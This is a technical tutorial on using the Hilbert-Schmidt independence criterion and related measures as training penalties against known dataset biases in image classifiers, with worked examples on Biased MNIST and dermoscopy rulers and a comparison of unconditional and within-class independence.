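# Using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion to remove a known bias from image classifiers

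## The problem: a digit classifier that reads the background colour

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the statistical dependence between two random variables using kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are. Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced it in 2005, and machine-learning researchers have since used it as a training penalty. If an engineer knows that an irrelevant property of the training images is associated with the label, they can add a term to the training loss that grows with the HSIC between that property and the network's internal features. This discourages the network from using the property to classify images. The property might be the landscape behind an animal, a ruler beside a mole or the colour behind a handwritten digit. The coloured digits are artificial, but they are a convenient running example because an experimenter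 can set exactly how strongly colour and digit are associated.

### Features, signal and bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) splits an image classification network into an encoder followed by a classifier. The encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers, the features Z, and the classifier, often a single linear layer, turns Z into a score for each class. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) allows the split at any intermediate layer or at the end of the network, in which case the features are the predictions themselves.

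Training adjusts both parts together. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over a batch of images. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower this average. The loss doesn't take into account which features of the image the network used, so the network can lower it by using a background that predicts the label, just as it can by using the digit.

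Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, separate two kinds of cue. The signal S is what makes the image an instance of its class, such as the shape and skin pattern of a frog. The bias variable B is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as the swamp where people tend to photograph frogs. They distinguish the two by intervention. A frog moved to a desert is still a frog, so the scenery belongs to B. An image with the usual bias value for its class (frog, swamp) is bias-aligned, and an image with another value (frog, desert) is bias-conflicting.

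In Reimers and colleagues' model of dataset bias, the unwanted property B and the label depend on each other in the training set but are independent in use. Fur colour fits this model when the training set contains bright dogs and dark cats. Some unwanted properties do not fit it, and Reimers and colleagues give the example of sex in a system that predicts absence from work. An employer may not want the system to take account of sex, but pregnancy affects how long people are away, so sex influences the quantity to be predicted.

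### How Biased MNIST works

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Bahng and colleagues built Biased MNIST from it by colouring the backgrounds. They assigned each of the ten digits its own colour. Each training image gets its digit's colour with probability ρ, the correlation level, and one of the other nine colours with probability 1 − ρ. The digit's shape is the signal and the background colour is the bias variable.

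At ρ = 1 the colour always identifies the digit. The unbiased setting is ρ = 0.1 rather than 0, because an image given one of the ten colours at random gets its digit's assigned colour a tenth of the time. The experiments use ρ values of 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) train image generators on the same dataset and also define ρ as the share of bias-aligned images. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, however, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use ρ for the share of images that break the pattern.

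Biased accuracy is a trained network's accuracy on test images with the same link between colour and digit as the training set. Unbiased accuracy is its accuracy on test images whose colours are independent of their digits, with equally many images for each of the hundred colour-digit pairs. If the accuracies for these pairs are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid with the assigned pairs on the diagonal, the unbiased accuracy is the average over the whole grid. Bahng and colleagues take the biased accuracy to be the average along the diagonal, which is slightly different from testing at the training ρ. A classifier that went by colour alone would score 100% on the diagonal but 99% on a test set with ρ = 0.99.

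Their plain network, with no measure against bias, has four convolutional layers with 7 × 7 filters, followed by an average of each feature map over the image and a linear classifier. The table gives its results as means over three runs, with standard errors for the unbiased accuracy. The second and last columns are calculated by simple arithmetic. The second gives the expected number of bias-conflicting images among 60,000, and the last gives the accuracy on bias-conflicting test images implied by the unbiased accuracy if the network classifies every bias-aligned image correctly.

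| Correlation level ρ | Bias-conflicting training images | Biased accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | Implied accuracy on bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 100% | 89.1% ± 0.1 | 87.9% |
| 0.995 | 300 | 100% | 72.1% ± 1.9 | 69.0% |
| 0.997 | 180 | 100% | 33.4% ± 12.1 | 26.0% |
| 0.999 | 60 | 100% | 10.4% ± 0.5 | 0.4% |

At ρ = 0.999 the network gets almost no bias-conflicting images right, even though all four classifiers look perfect on biased accuracy alone. Guessing would get 10% right, so the network does far worse than chance, as one would expect if it names the digit that belongs to the colour. The failure is much milder at ρ = 0.99. About 600 counterexamples, or 60 per digit, are enough for the network to learn a good deal about shape without any help, which leaves less for a debiasing method to correct.

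At 0.997, the standard error of 12.1 over three runs means a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so identical training from different random starts gave very different classifiers. A single run at this level is therefore weak evidence for or against any method. Later papers also report different baselines for nominally the same test, so the table is more a record of one experiment than a fixed reference point.

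### Why training settles on the colour

Shape predicts the digit in practically every training image, while colour fails in up to one in a hundred. A network could therefore reach a lower loss by learning shape alone, so it is not obvious why it would rely on colour at all. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this puzzle in a linear model small enough to analyse. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate equals y, another is ten times a shortcut variable that agrees with y in 90% of the training samples, and 298 more are random noise.

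The model was trained on 1,000 samples and tested on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, with a loss around one billionth, but test accuracy stayed under 40%. The model had used the shortcut for the samples where it worked and had in effect memorised the remaining hundred or so by fitting their noise.

This happens because many solutions fit linearly separable data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still classifies every sample by a set margin. The shortcut coordinate is ten times as large as the reliable one, so a small weight on it gives a large margin. With hundreds of noise coordinates available, the model also needs only small weights to memorise the exceptions. A training loss near zero therefore doesn't show that the network has found the signal, and training for longer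 may not help. Puli and colleagues assumed the factor of ten to mirror the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first, so their model explains why this early preference lasts but not where it comes from.

Part of the head start comes from the number of samples that share the biased attribute. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks on clustered data in which most samples share that attribute. Such a network learns the directions belonging to the large clusters fastest, and these directions keep a larger influence on its output after training has converged. This held even when the training method controlled the margins, so the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause. Their experiments on photographs with ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, were consistent with this.

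Colour also seems to be easy to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment in which several cues predicted the label equally well. Whatever their architecture, networks relied more on colour than on scale, more on scale than on shape, and more on shape than on orientation. The proposed reason is simplicity, measured roughly by how few parameters a network needs to fit the labels from a cue alone. Simplicity can even outweigh predictive accuracy. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reviews cases in which networks relied on the less predictive of two features.

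### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

If the network should not use colour, its features should carry no information about colour that the classifier could exploit. Papers often describe this as "decorrelating" the features from the bias, but removing correlation alone is not enough, because correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two variables. The stronger condition is independence, which means that knowing the value of one variable does not change the distribution of the other.

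A feature can be uncorrelated with the background colour and still depend on it. Let B be −1 for a blue background, 0 for grey and 1 for red, each with probability one third, and let the feature Z = B² record how strongly tinted the background is. B has mean zero, and so does B × Z, which equals B³. The covariance of B and Z, the mean of their product minus the product of their means, is therefore zero. Yet B completely determines Z, which is 0 exactly when the background is grey. A penalty on correlation would not penalise this feature, so the classifier could still use it to pick out the digit that goes with grey.

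Zero correlation and independence are equivalent when the inputs follow a normal distribution and both quantities are linear functions of them, a special case that Bahng and colleagues use in a proof. Image networks are far from linear, and a later layer can often recover information that a linear fit to an earlier layer misses. From here on, decorrelating features from a bias variable means making them independent of it. The reason for using HSIC is that, with suitable kernels, it is zero only under independence.

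### A ruler beside the lesion

The same problem has real consequences in skin-cancer images. Reimers and colleagues point out that dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a lesion they suspect is malignant, because knowing whether it grows helps with the diagnosis. The lesion's appearance is the signal here, and the scale is the bias variable. The scale is therefore correlated with malignancy in the training images, but it has no effect on whether a lesion is malignant.

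In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network already approved for the market. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, 23 of them melanomas, and changed nothing else. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the benign lesions as benign. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%, while the share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly. Because the lesions were the same throughout, the bars must have caused the additional false alarms. The experiment cannot show what in the training data made the network respond this way.

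In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) deliberately skewed a training set so that rulers correlated with melanoma. The resulting network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999 on plain test images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers added. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking of malignant above benign, and 0.5 is chance. The drop shows that a ruler can become a shortcut, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary data, because they chose the amount of skew to reproduce a known failure.

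The problem persists in newer networks. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, lists embedded rulers among the cues that current classifiers exploit. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Xu and colleagues looked for the same kind of fault in models that take both text and images.

### With bias labels and without

An engineer's options for dealing with a ruler or a colour depend first on whether each training image is labelled with its bias value. Biased MNIST has these labels because the experimenter chose the background colours, and job applications often state the applicant's gender. With bias labels, one can measure the dependence between Z and B directly and penalise it.

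In other datasets, somebody has to label the bias. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei worked with 35,574 skin images. They could find surgical ink by its colour and check the results by eye, but had to label the rulers entirely by hand. They add that untrained people can often spot such artefacts quickly, so the labelling requires time more than expertise.

Some biases can't realistically be labelled by hand. Networks that classify photographs rely heavily on surface texture, and nobody can list all the textures in a photo collection, let alone assign one to every image. Bahng and colleagues designed ReBias for this situation. It replaces the missing labels with a second network so limited that it can detect little except the bias.

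Methods that work without labels still need some information about which cue to use. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that if every training image were bias-aligned, colour and shape would solve the task as posed equally well, and no method could tell which one the engineer meant. The missing information could come from a few bias-conflicting images, some data from the intended use, or a person's judgement about which cue is suspect.

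## Measuring dependence on a batch of images

The network trains on batches of m images. For image i, it computes a feature vector zᵢ, and the bias label bᵢ gives the image's background colour. The penalty must reduce the batch to one number that is near zero when the features Z and bias labels B are independent, grows with their dependence, and has a gradient with respect to the features. Feature vectors are long and continuous, so practically no two images share one, and counting how often each feature value occurs with each colour won't work. HSIC instead compares images in pairs, and is large when images with similar colours also tend to have similar features.

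### Kernels and the spaces behind them

The simplest similarity score k(x, x′) is the linear kernel, the dot product xᵀx′. The exact-match kernel is 1 if the two items are equal and 0 otherwise. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. *MixCIT* (2026), a paper on independence tests for mixed data, uses the exact-match kernel for discrete variables and the Gaussian kernel for continuous ones. For debiasing, the exact-match kernel likewise suits colour labels and the Gaussian kernel suits features. An exact-match kernel on the features would give no useful gradient, since a small change in a feature vector almost never creates or breaks a match.

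Kernels must be symmetric and positive definite, which means the table of values for any set of items has no negative eigenvalues. Every such function is an inner product in some vector space: k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, where φ maps an item to a vector. The map φ comes from the kernel and is separate from the network that computes the features Z. For the linear kernel, φ(x) is x itself. For exact matches among ten colours, φ(x) has ten coordinates, with a 1 in the position of the colour and 0 elsewhere. For the Gaussian kernel, φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates, but nobody has to compute them because the formulas for HSIC use only the kernel values.

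This space is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each vector f in it also defines a function, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, so choosing a kernel means choosing a family of functions.

### From covariance to HSIC

In the earlier example of the tinted backgrounds, where Z = B², B and Z had zero covariance, but the covariance of B² and Z is 2/9. Applying a suitable function to B can therefore reveal the dependence. Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, cite Alfréd Rényi's general result that two variables are independent if every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every such function of the other. Nobody can check all these functions one by one, but kernels make it possible to check large families of them at once.

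Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, did this by computing the covariance after mapping both variables into kernel spaces. Let φ be the map for the features, ψ the map for the bias variable, and μ_Z and μ_B the means of φ(Z) and ψ(B). The cross-covariance operator is

C = E[(φ(Z) − μ_Z) ⊗ (ψ(B) − μ_B)],

where ⊗ is the outer product. If both spaces have finitely many coordinates, C is an ordinary matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the covariance between coordinate i of φ(Z) and coordinate j of ψ(B). HSIC is the sum of the squares of all the entries. For a matrix this sum is the squared Frobenius norm, and the Hilbert-Schmidt norm extends it to infinitely many coordinates:

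HSIC(Z, B) = ‖C‖²_HS.

HSIC is also a sum of squared covariances between functions, as *Nonlinear Sparse Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis for Multi-view High-dimensional Data* (2025) explains. The first term comes from the function of Z and the function of B, each of norm one, that have the largest covariance. The second comes from the best pair orthogonal to the first, and so on. So no pair of norm-one functions has a covariance above the square root of HSIC.

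This bound matters for debiasing because the later layers of a network are functions of the features. If HSIC is small, a smooth function of the features can covary only slightly with the colour. The bound grows in proportion to the function's norm, so it is looser for functions that change sharply, which have large norms. If HSIC is small but not zero, a later layer could therefore still recover the colour through a sharp enough function.

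### HSIC for discrete variables

With exact-match kernels on two discrete variables, the coordinates of φ and ψ are indicators, equal to 1 when the variable takes a given value. The covariance of two indicators is the probability that both equal 1 minus the product of their separate probabilities. Squaring and adding gives

HSIC(Z, B) = Σ [p(b, z) − p(b)p(z)]²,

with the sum running over all combinations of b and z. This is the squared distance between the actual table of joint probabilities and the table that independence would produce.

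For the tinted backgrounds, each of the combinations (B, Z) = (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) has probability 1/3, and the other three have probability 0. Under independence, each combination with Z = 1 would have probability 2/9 and each with Z = 0 would have 1/9. The differences at Z = 1 and Z = 0 are 1/9 and −1/9 for blue, the same for red, and −2/9 and 2/9 for grey. Their squares add up to 12/81, or about 0.148, so HSIC detects the dependence even though the covariance is zero.

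The formula also gives the dependence between colour and digit in Biased MNIST. If the ten digits are equally common, it simplifies to (ρ − 0.1)²/9, which is 0 at ρ = 0.1, about 0.088 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.09 at ρ = 1. Features that recorded only the digit, identified perfectly from its shape, would therefore still have an HSIC of about 0.088 with the colour at ρ = 0.99. This is one reason to consider independence within each class instead.

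### When zero means independence

Independent variables always have an HSIC of zero, but the converse requires suitable kernels. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions of X always give different means of φ(X). According to *A low variance consistent test of relative dependency* (2014), if each kernel is characteristic on its own domain, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. The theorem in Gretton and colleagues' original paper used a related condition, requiring compact domains and universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. So is the exact-match kernel on a finite set of colours, because the mean of its indicator vectors is the list of the colours' probabilities.

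With a linear kernel, the mean of φ(X) is the mean of X. Many distributions share a mean, so the linear kernel is not characteristic. With linear kernels for both variables, HSIC is the sum of the squared ordinary covariances, which is zero for the tinted backgrounds.

With a linear kernel on the features, HSIC is zero whenever the average feature vector is the same for every colour, even if the kernel on the colour is exact-match. If the features were tightly clustered for red images and widely scattered for blue ones around the same average, a later layer could tell red from blue, but the penalty would be zero.

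*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of its experiments. However, those experiments measured how similar related sets of features were across the layers of trained networks. Detecting dependence is harder with a training penalty, because gradient descent can move the dependence into a form the kernel does not detect.

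HSIC should also take the whole feature vector as input at once. Two binary features can each be independent of a two-valued colour and still determine it together, for example if the colour is red exactly when they differ. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, tested this kind of pattern while using HSIC for the opposite purpose, finding the inputs that depend most on a label. They hid two relevant inputs among 20 of pure noise. A search that started from the full set and removed the least useful inputs found the right two even with few samples, whereas methods that scored each input separately failed.

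### Real pairs against shuffled pairs

HSIC can also be read as a distance between two probability distributions: the joint distribution of Z and B, and the product of their marginal distributions. The real pairs in the batch come from the joint distribution. Shuffling the colours among the images, while leaving the features alone, produces pairs that come from the product of the marginals in the limit of many images. Shuffling destroys any link between Z and B, so the two distributions are the same only if Z and B were already independent.

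The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the distance between their means in a kernel space or, equivalently, the largest difference in average value that any function of norm at most one has under the two distributions. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, set out the connection. The similarity of two pairs (z, b) and (z′, b′) is the product k(z, z′) l(b, b′), where l is the kernel on the bias variable. With this product kernel, HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Multiplying out the square gives

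HSIC(Z, B) = E[k(Z, Z′) l(B, B′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] E[l(B, B′)] − 2 E[ k̄(Z) l̄(B) ].

Here Z′ and B′ are the features and colour of a second image drawn independently of the first, k̄(Z) is the average similarity of an image's features to those of a random image, and l̄(B) is the same average for its colour. The first term describes the real pairs, the second describes the shuffled pairs, and the third compares the two. Every term is an average of kernel values, so one can estimate it from a batch without modelling any distribution.

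Kornblith and colleagues point out that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, although both are zero when the variables are independent and the kernels are suitable. The HSIC value is therefore not an amount of information in bits.

### The plug-in estimator

To estimate HSIC from a batch, first fill in two m × m kernel matrices, K with entries k(zᵢ, zⱼ) and L with entries l(bᵢ, bⱼ). The plug-in estimator is

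HSIC₀ = tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)², with H = I − 11ᵀ/m,

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of m ones, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying a kernel matrix by H on both sides subtracts its row and column means and adds back the overall mean. The trace then multiplies the two centred matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. A pair of images raises the total if it is more similar than average in both features and colour, or less similar than average in both.

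Bahng and colleagues use this form to explain what minimising HSIC does to a network. The penalty pushes apart the features of two images that are relatively similar in the quantity to be avoided, and pulls together the features of two that are relatively dissimilar in it.

H may appear in print with 1/m² in place of 1/m, a mistake that changes the result. A centring matrix has to turn a column of ones into zeros, and only 1/m does this. For example, if four images, two of each colour, have identical features, those features carry no information about colour. The correct formula gives 0, but the version with 1/m² gives 1/2.

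Some papers, including *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), divide by m² instead of (m − 1)². This is also legitimate because the result equals the HSIC of the distribution that puts probability 1/m on each image in the batch. The two versions differ by a factor of 16/9 for a batch of four images, but by less than 1% for a batch of 256.

### The corrected estimator

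The plug-in estimator tends to be too high. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, trace the excess to the diagonals of the kernel matrices, where each image meets itself. An image always matches itself perfectly in both features and colour, which looks like dependence even when there is none. Song and colleagues removed this effect and published the result again in a longer article, *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012). Set the diagonals of K and L to zero and call the new matrices K̃ and L̃. The corrected estimator is

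HSIC₁ = 1/(m(m − 3)) × [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − (2/(m − 2)) × 1ᵀK̃L̃1 ].

The expression 1ᵀK̃1 is the sum of all entries of K̃, and 1ᵀK̃L̃1 multiplies each image's row sum in K̃ by its row sum in L̃ and adds up the products. The whole formula is a shortcut for averaging over all sets of four different images, so it needs a batch of at least four. Its average over random batches equals the true HSIC, so statisticians call it unbiased and the plug-in estimator biased. This meaning of "bias" is unrelated to bias in a dataset.

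Four images are enough to work through both formulas by hand. Let their colours be (0, 0, 1, 1), and use exact-match kernels for both colours and features. Suppose first that the features are also (0, 0, 1, 1). Every entry of the centred matrices is then 1/2 or −1/2, with the same signs in both, so the trace is 16 × 1/4 = 4 and the plug-in value is 4/9. For the corrected value, K̃ and L̃ each have four ones, so tr(K̃L̃) = 4, (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) = 16 and 1ᵀK̃L̃1 = 4. The corrected value is therefore (4 + 16/6 − 4)/4 = 2/3.

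Now let the features be (0, 1, 0, 1), so that each feature value occurs once with each colour. The positive and negative products in the trace cancel, and the plug-in value is 0. In the corrected formula, tr(K̃L̃) falls to 0 because no two different images share both a feature value and a colour, while the other sums stay the same. The corrected value is (0 + 16/6 − 4)/4 = −1/3.

The corrected estimator can be negative because it is a combination of averages, not the squared norm of anything computed from the batch. The errors in these averages must cancel over many batches. The table shows how they cancel when the features are four fair coin tosses, independent of the colours, so all 16 outcomes are equally likely.

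| Features, given colours (0, 0, 1, 1) | Outcomes | Plug-in | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colours, as in (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Split evenly within each colour, as in (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | −1/3 |
| One image differs from the other three | 8 | 1/9 | 0 |
| All four the same | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the 16 outcomes | | 1/9 | 0 |

The true HSIC is zero here, but two of the outcomes look perfectly dependent by chance. An estimator can average zero only if it is negative for some other outcomes. The plug-in estimator is never negative, so its average is above zero, at 1/9. Rounding negative corrected values up to zero would bring back part of this error, giving an average of 1/12.

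If Z and B are independent, the true HSIC is 0, but the plug-in estimate is positive on average. When every item has similarity 1 to itself, that average is (1 − k̄)(1 − l̄)/(m − 1), where k̄ and l̄ are now the average similarities of two different images in features and in colour. For ten equally common colours and an independent feature with ten equally common values, the average is about 0.026 in a batch of 32 and 0.003 in a batch of 256. Complete dependence would give a true HSIC of 0.09, so the error is substantial in the smaller batch. The error also affects training, because the network can reduce it by making the features of different images more alike, whether or not those features carry information about colour.

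Bahng and colleagues use the corrected estimator in their training loss and the plug-in estimator only for analysis. Greenfeld and Shalit, who train regression models so that the prediction errors are independent of the inputs, compute the plug-in estimator on each batch. Either choice can work, but a reported HSIC value is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the estimator, the kernels and the batch size.

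The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can still be imprecise. Song and colleagues prove that, for non-negative kernels bounded by 1, the corrected estimate from m images lies within 8√(log(2/δ)/m) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 256 images and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.96, ten times the largest possible HSIC between colour and digit. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't measure how much estimates vary in practice, but it also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate at ordinary batch sizes.

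### Normalised HSIC

HSIC depends on the scale of the features. With a linear kernel, halving every feature divides HSIC by four, although the next layer can double its weights and make the same predictions as before. A Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth has a similar weakness: if all the features shrink towards a single point, every similarity approaches 1 and HSIC approaches 0. Normalised HSIC, better known as centred kernel alignment (CKA), divides by the dependence of each variable on itself:

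CKA(Z, B) = HSIC(Z, B)/√(HSIC(Z, Z) × HSIC(B, B)).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes normalised HSIC as the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices. It ranges from 0 to 1. With a linear kernel, rescaling the features does not change it. With a Gaussian kernel, this is true only if the bandwidth scales with the features, such as a bandwidth set to a fixed fraction of the median distance between the images' features.

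For the tinted backgrounds with exact-match kernels, HSIC(B, B) is 18/81 and HSIC(Z, Z) is 16/81, so the normalised value is 12/√(18 × 16), or about 0.71. It is below 1 because Z does not distinguish red from blue. In the four-image example, the plug-in version gives 1 for the features that follow the colours and 0 for those split evenly. The corrected version gives 1 and −1/2 respectively.

Normalising makes the plug-in error easier to see. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared unrelated matrices of random numbers. With a linear kernel, the plug-in score rose as the number of features outgrew the number of samples, while the corrected score stayed near zero. They also quote an approximate formula for the plug-in score of unrelated random data, which gives about 0.80 for two sets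 of 512 features measured on 128 images. An engineer comparing the features of two networks on a small batch could easily mistake this for strong dependence.

Even the corrected version of CKA still has some bias, because it is a ratio and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so an engineer can reduce the estimator's bias but not eliminate it.

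### Distance covariance

Some debiasing methods use distance correlation, which statisticians developed separately from HSIC. It starts from distance covariance, which has the same three terms as the formula for HSIC but uses distances between items in place of similarities:

V²(Z, B) = E[‖Z − Z′‖ ‖B − B′‖] + E‖Z − Z′‖ E‖B − B′‖ − 2 E[ d̄(Z) d̄(B) ],

where d̄ is the average distance from an item to a random one. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that this is HSIC with a particular kernel, multiplied by four. The kernel is

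k(z, z′) = ½(‖z − z₀‖ + ‖z′ − z₀‖ − ‖z − z′‖),

and any fixed point z₀ gives the same result. Dividing V²(Z, B) by the square root of V²(Z, Z) × V²(B, B) gives the squared distance correlation, which is therefore CKA with the distance kernel. With ordinary Euclidean distances it is zero only under independence, provided that the relevant moments are finite.

This kernel is convenient because it has no bandwidth to set, but the exponent on the distance is still a choice. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that ordinary distance, with an exponent of 1, belongs to a family with exponents between 0 and 2, and that other members can give more powerful independence tests. At an exponent of exactly 2, with z₀ at the origin, the kernel becomes linear and the measure detects only covariance.

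The choice of kernel also changes the score for the same data. For the tinted backgrounds, V² is 8/81 and the squared distance correlation is about 0.32, compared with 0.71 for CKA with exact-match kernels. This is partly because distance treats blue and red as further from each other than either is from grey, whereas exact matching treats all three colours as equally different. The ten background colours in Biased MNIST have no natural order, so coding them as the numbers 0 to 9 and using distances would impose an arbitrary one. Indicator vectors avoid this because they put every two different colours the same distance apart.

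## Choosing which independence to demand: over all images or within each class

An engineer who adds an HSIC penalty must choose which images to compare. Unconditional independence, written Z ⊥ B, requires the features Z to have the same distribution for every background colour B across the whole training set. Conditional independence, Z ⊥ B | Y, requires this only among images with the same digit label Y. Colour and digit are correlated in the training set, so a classifier that uses only shape satisfies the conditional requirement but violates the unconditional one.

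### What a perfect classifier scores

Suppose the features record only the digit. With exact-match kernels, their HSIC with the colour in Biased MNIST is the (ρ − 0.1)²/9 from the previous section, which at ρ = 0.99 is 98% of its maximum. Within a class, the same features are independent of colour because they take the same value for every image. The table compares these features with two other kinds at ρ = 0.99.

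| What the features record | Best training accuracy | HSIC over all images | Average HSIC within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| The digit only | 100% | 0.0880 | 0 |
| The colour only | 99% | 0.0900 | 0.00013 |

An unconditional penalty is almost as high when the network uses the digit as when it uses the colour, and the network can lower it much further only by discarding information about the digit. Under full independence, the network would have to predict each digit equally often on red images and on blue ones, although 99% of the images of any one colour show the same digit. It could then classify at most 11% of the training images correctly, or 1.1 − ρ in general. A moderate penalty weight gives a compromise between this and ordinary training. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025)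 describe more generally how penalties against shortcuts can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

The conditional penalty is also weak when the bias is strong. In the last column of the table, a network that uses only the colour scores just 0.00013, because 99% of the images in each class share one colour and leave little variation to detect. For ρ near 1 the score is roughly (4/3)(1 − ρ)², so it shrinks quickly as the bias grows. A penalty weight that works for unconditional HSIC may therefore be hundreds of times too small for the conditional version. Normalising HSIC within each class corrects the scale, but the estimate still depends on a few bias-conflicting images.

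### The theorem and its assumptions

In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, the published version of their preprint, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) prove that the best classifier satisfies conditional but not unconditional independence. The proof adds a causal direction to their model of dataset bias. In this model, S alone determines the label, and S also influences B in the training set because people collect images to show cats or dogs and accept whatever fur colours come with them.

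One example is a car camera that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so the images of aquaplaning come from a special facility. The location is therefore correlated with standing water in the training images, but not on ordinary roads.

Their proof covers the case where every relation is linear. Split the bias variable into a part that follows the signal and a part B* that is independent of it:

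B = α₁S + α₂B*, Y = ζ₁S.

The optimal classifier recovers S from the image and outputs F = ζ₁S. Its covariance with the bias variable is

Cov(F, B) = α₁ζ₁ Var(S),

which is zero only if the signal never varies, the training set is unbiased (α₁ = 0) or the label does not depend on the signal (ζ₁ = 0). For conditional independence, the proof uses the partial covariance, which subtracts whatever a linear regression on the label explains:

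Cov(F, B | Y) = Cov(F, B) − Cov(F, Y) Cov(B, Y)/Var(Y) = α₁ζ₁ Var(S) − α₁ζ₁ Var(S) = 0.

An unconditional penalty does harm because the first covariance contains the factor ζ₁, which lets the network reduce the covariance by weakening the link between its output and the signal.

The result for the final predictions doesn't depend on linearity. A perfect prediction equals the label, so within each class it is constant and therefore independent of the bias. Intermediate features need a stronger assumption because they usually contain information beyond the label. In Biased MNIST, the colour is random once the digit is fixed, so features that describe handwriting style are also independent of colour within a class.

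The choice is less clear for the ruler beside the lesion. Since rulers tend to mark suspicious lesions, benign lesions with rulers probably look more like melanomas than those without. Features that measure this appearance would depend on the ruler even within the benign class, so a conditional penalty would discourage them. The linear proof excludes this case because, in its setting, fixing Y also fixes S. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) notes a related limitation of its penalties, which discard more information than necessary when a common cause links the bias variable to the useful part of the input.

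The theorem also does not apply to the earlier example of predicting absence from work, which falls outside the bias model. The choice of criterion there depends on what the employer considers fair.

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) reaches the same criterion for a wider range of causes. In its model, the label causes the image, as a disease changes what a scan shows. The bias may come from a common cause, sample selection, or an unwanted intermediate variable. In each case, predictions that are independent of all the bias variables given the label no longer rely on the unwanted paths. A constant prediction also meets this condition, so the classification loss is still necessary.

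Their result requires every bias value to occur with every label. Biased MNIST meets this requirement in principle whenever ρ is below 1. But at ρ = 0.999, the training set has only about 60 bias-conflicting images for 90 possible combinations of digit and colour, which leaves many combinations without an example.

### Measuring dependence within classes

When the labels are categories, the simplest measure is the average over classes:

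HSIC(Z, B | Y) = Σ p(y) HSIC(Z, B | Y = y).

One can estimate the within-class criterion by sorting the batch by class, computing the corrected estimator in each group and averaging the results, weighted by group size. With suitable kernels, the true value is zero only if features and bias are independent in every class. Veitch and colleagues build their conditional penalty similarly, by summing one maximum mean discrepancy per class. The drawback of splitting by class is that each estimate uses only a fraction of the batch.

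Reimers and colleagues use a formula that keeps the batch together. Let K, L and M be the kernel matrices for the features, bias labels and class labels, and let K_c = HKH, L_c = HLH and M_c = HMH be their centred versions. The penalty is

tr(K_c R L_c R), with R = (I + M_c/m)⁻¹.

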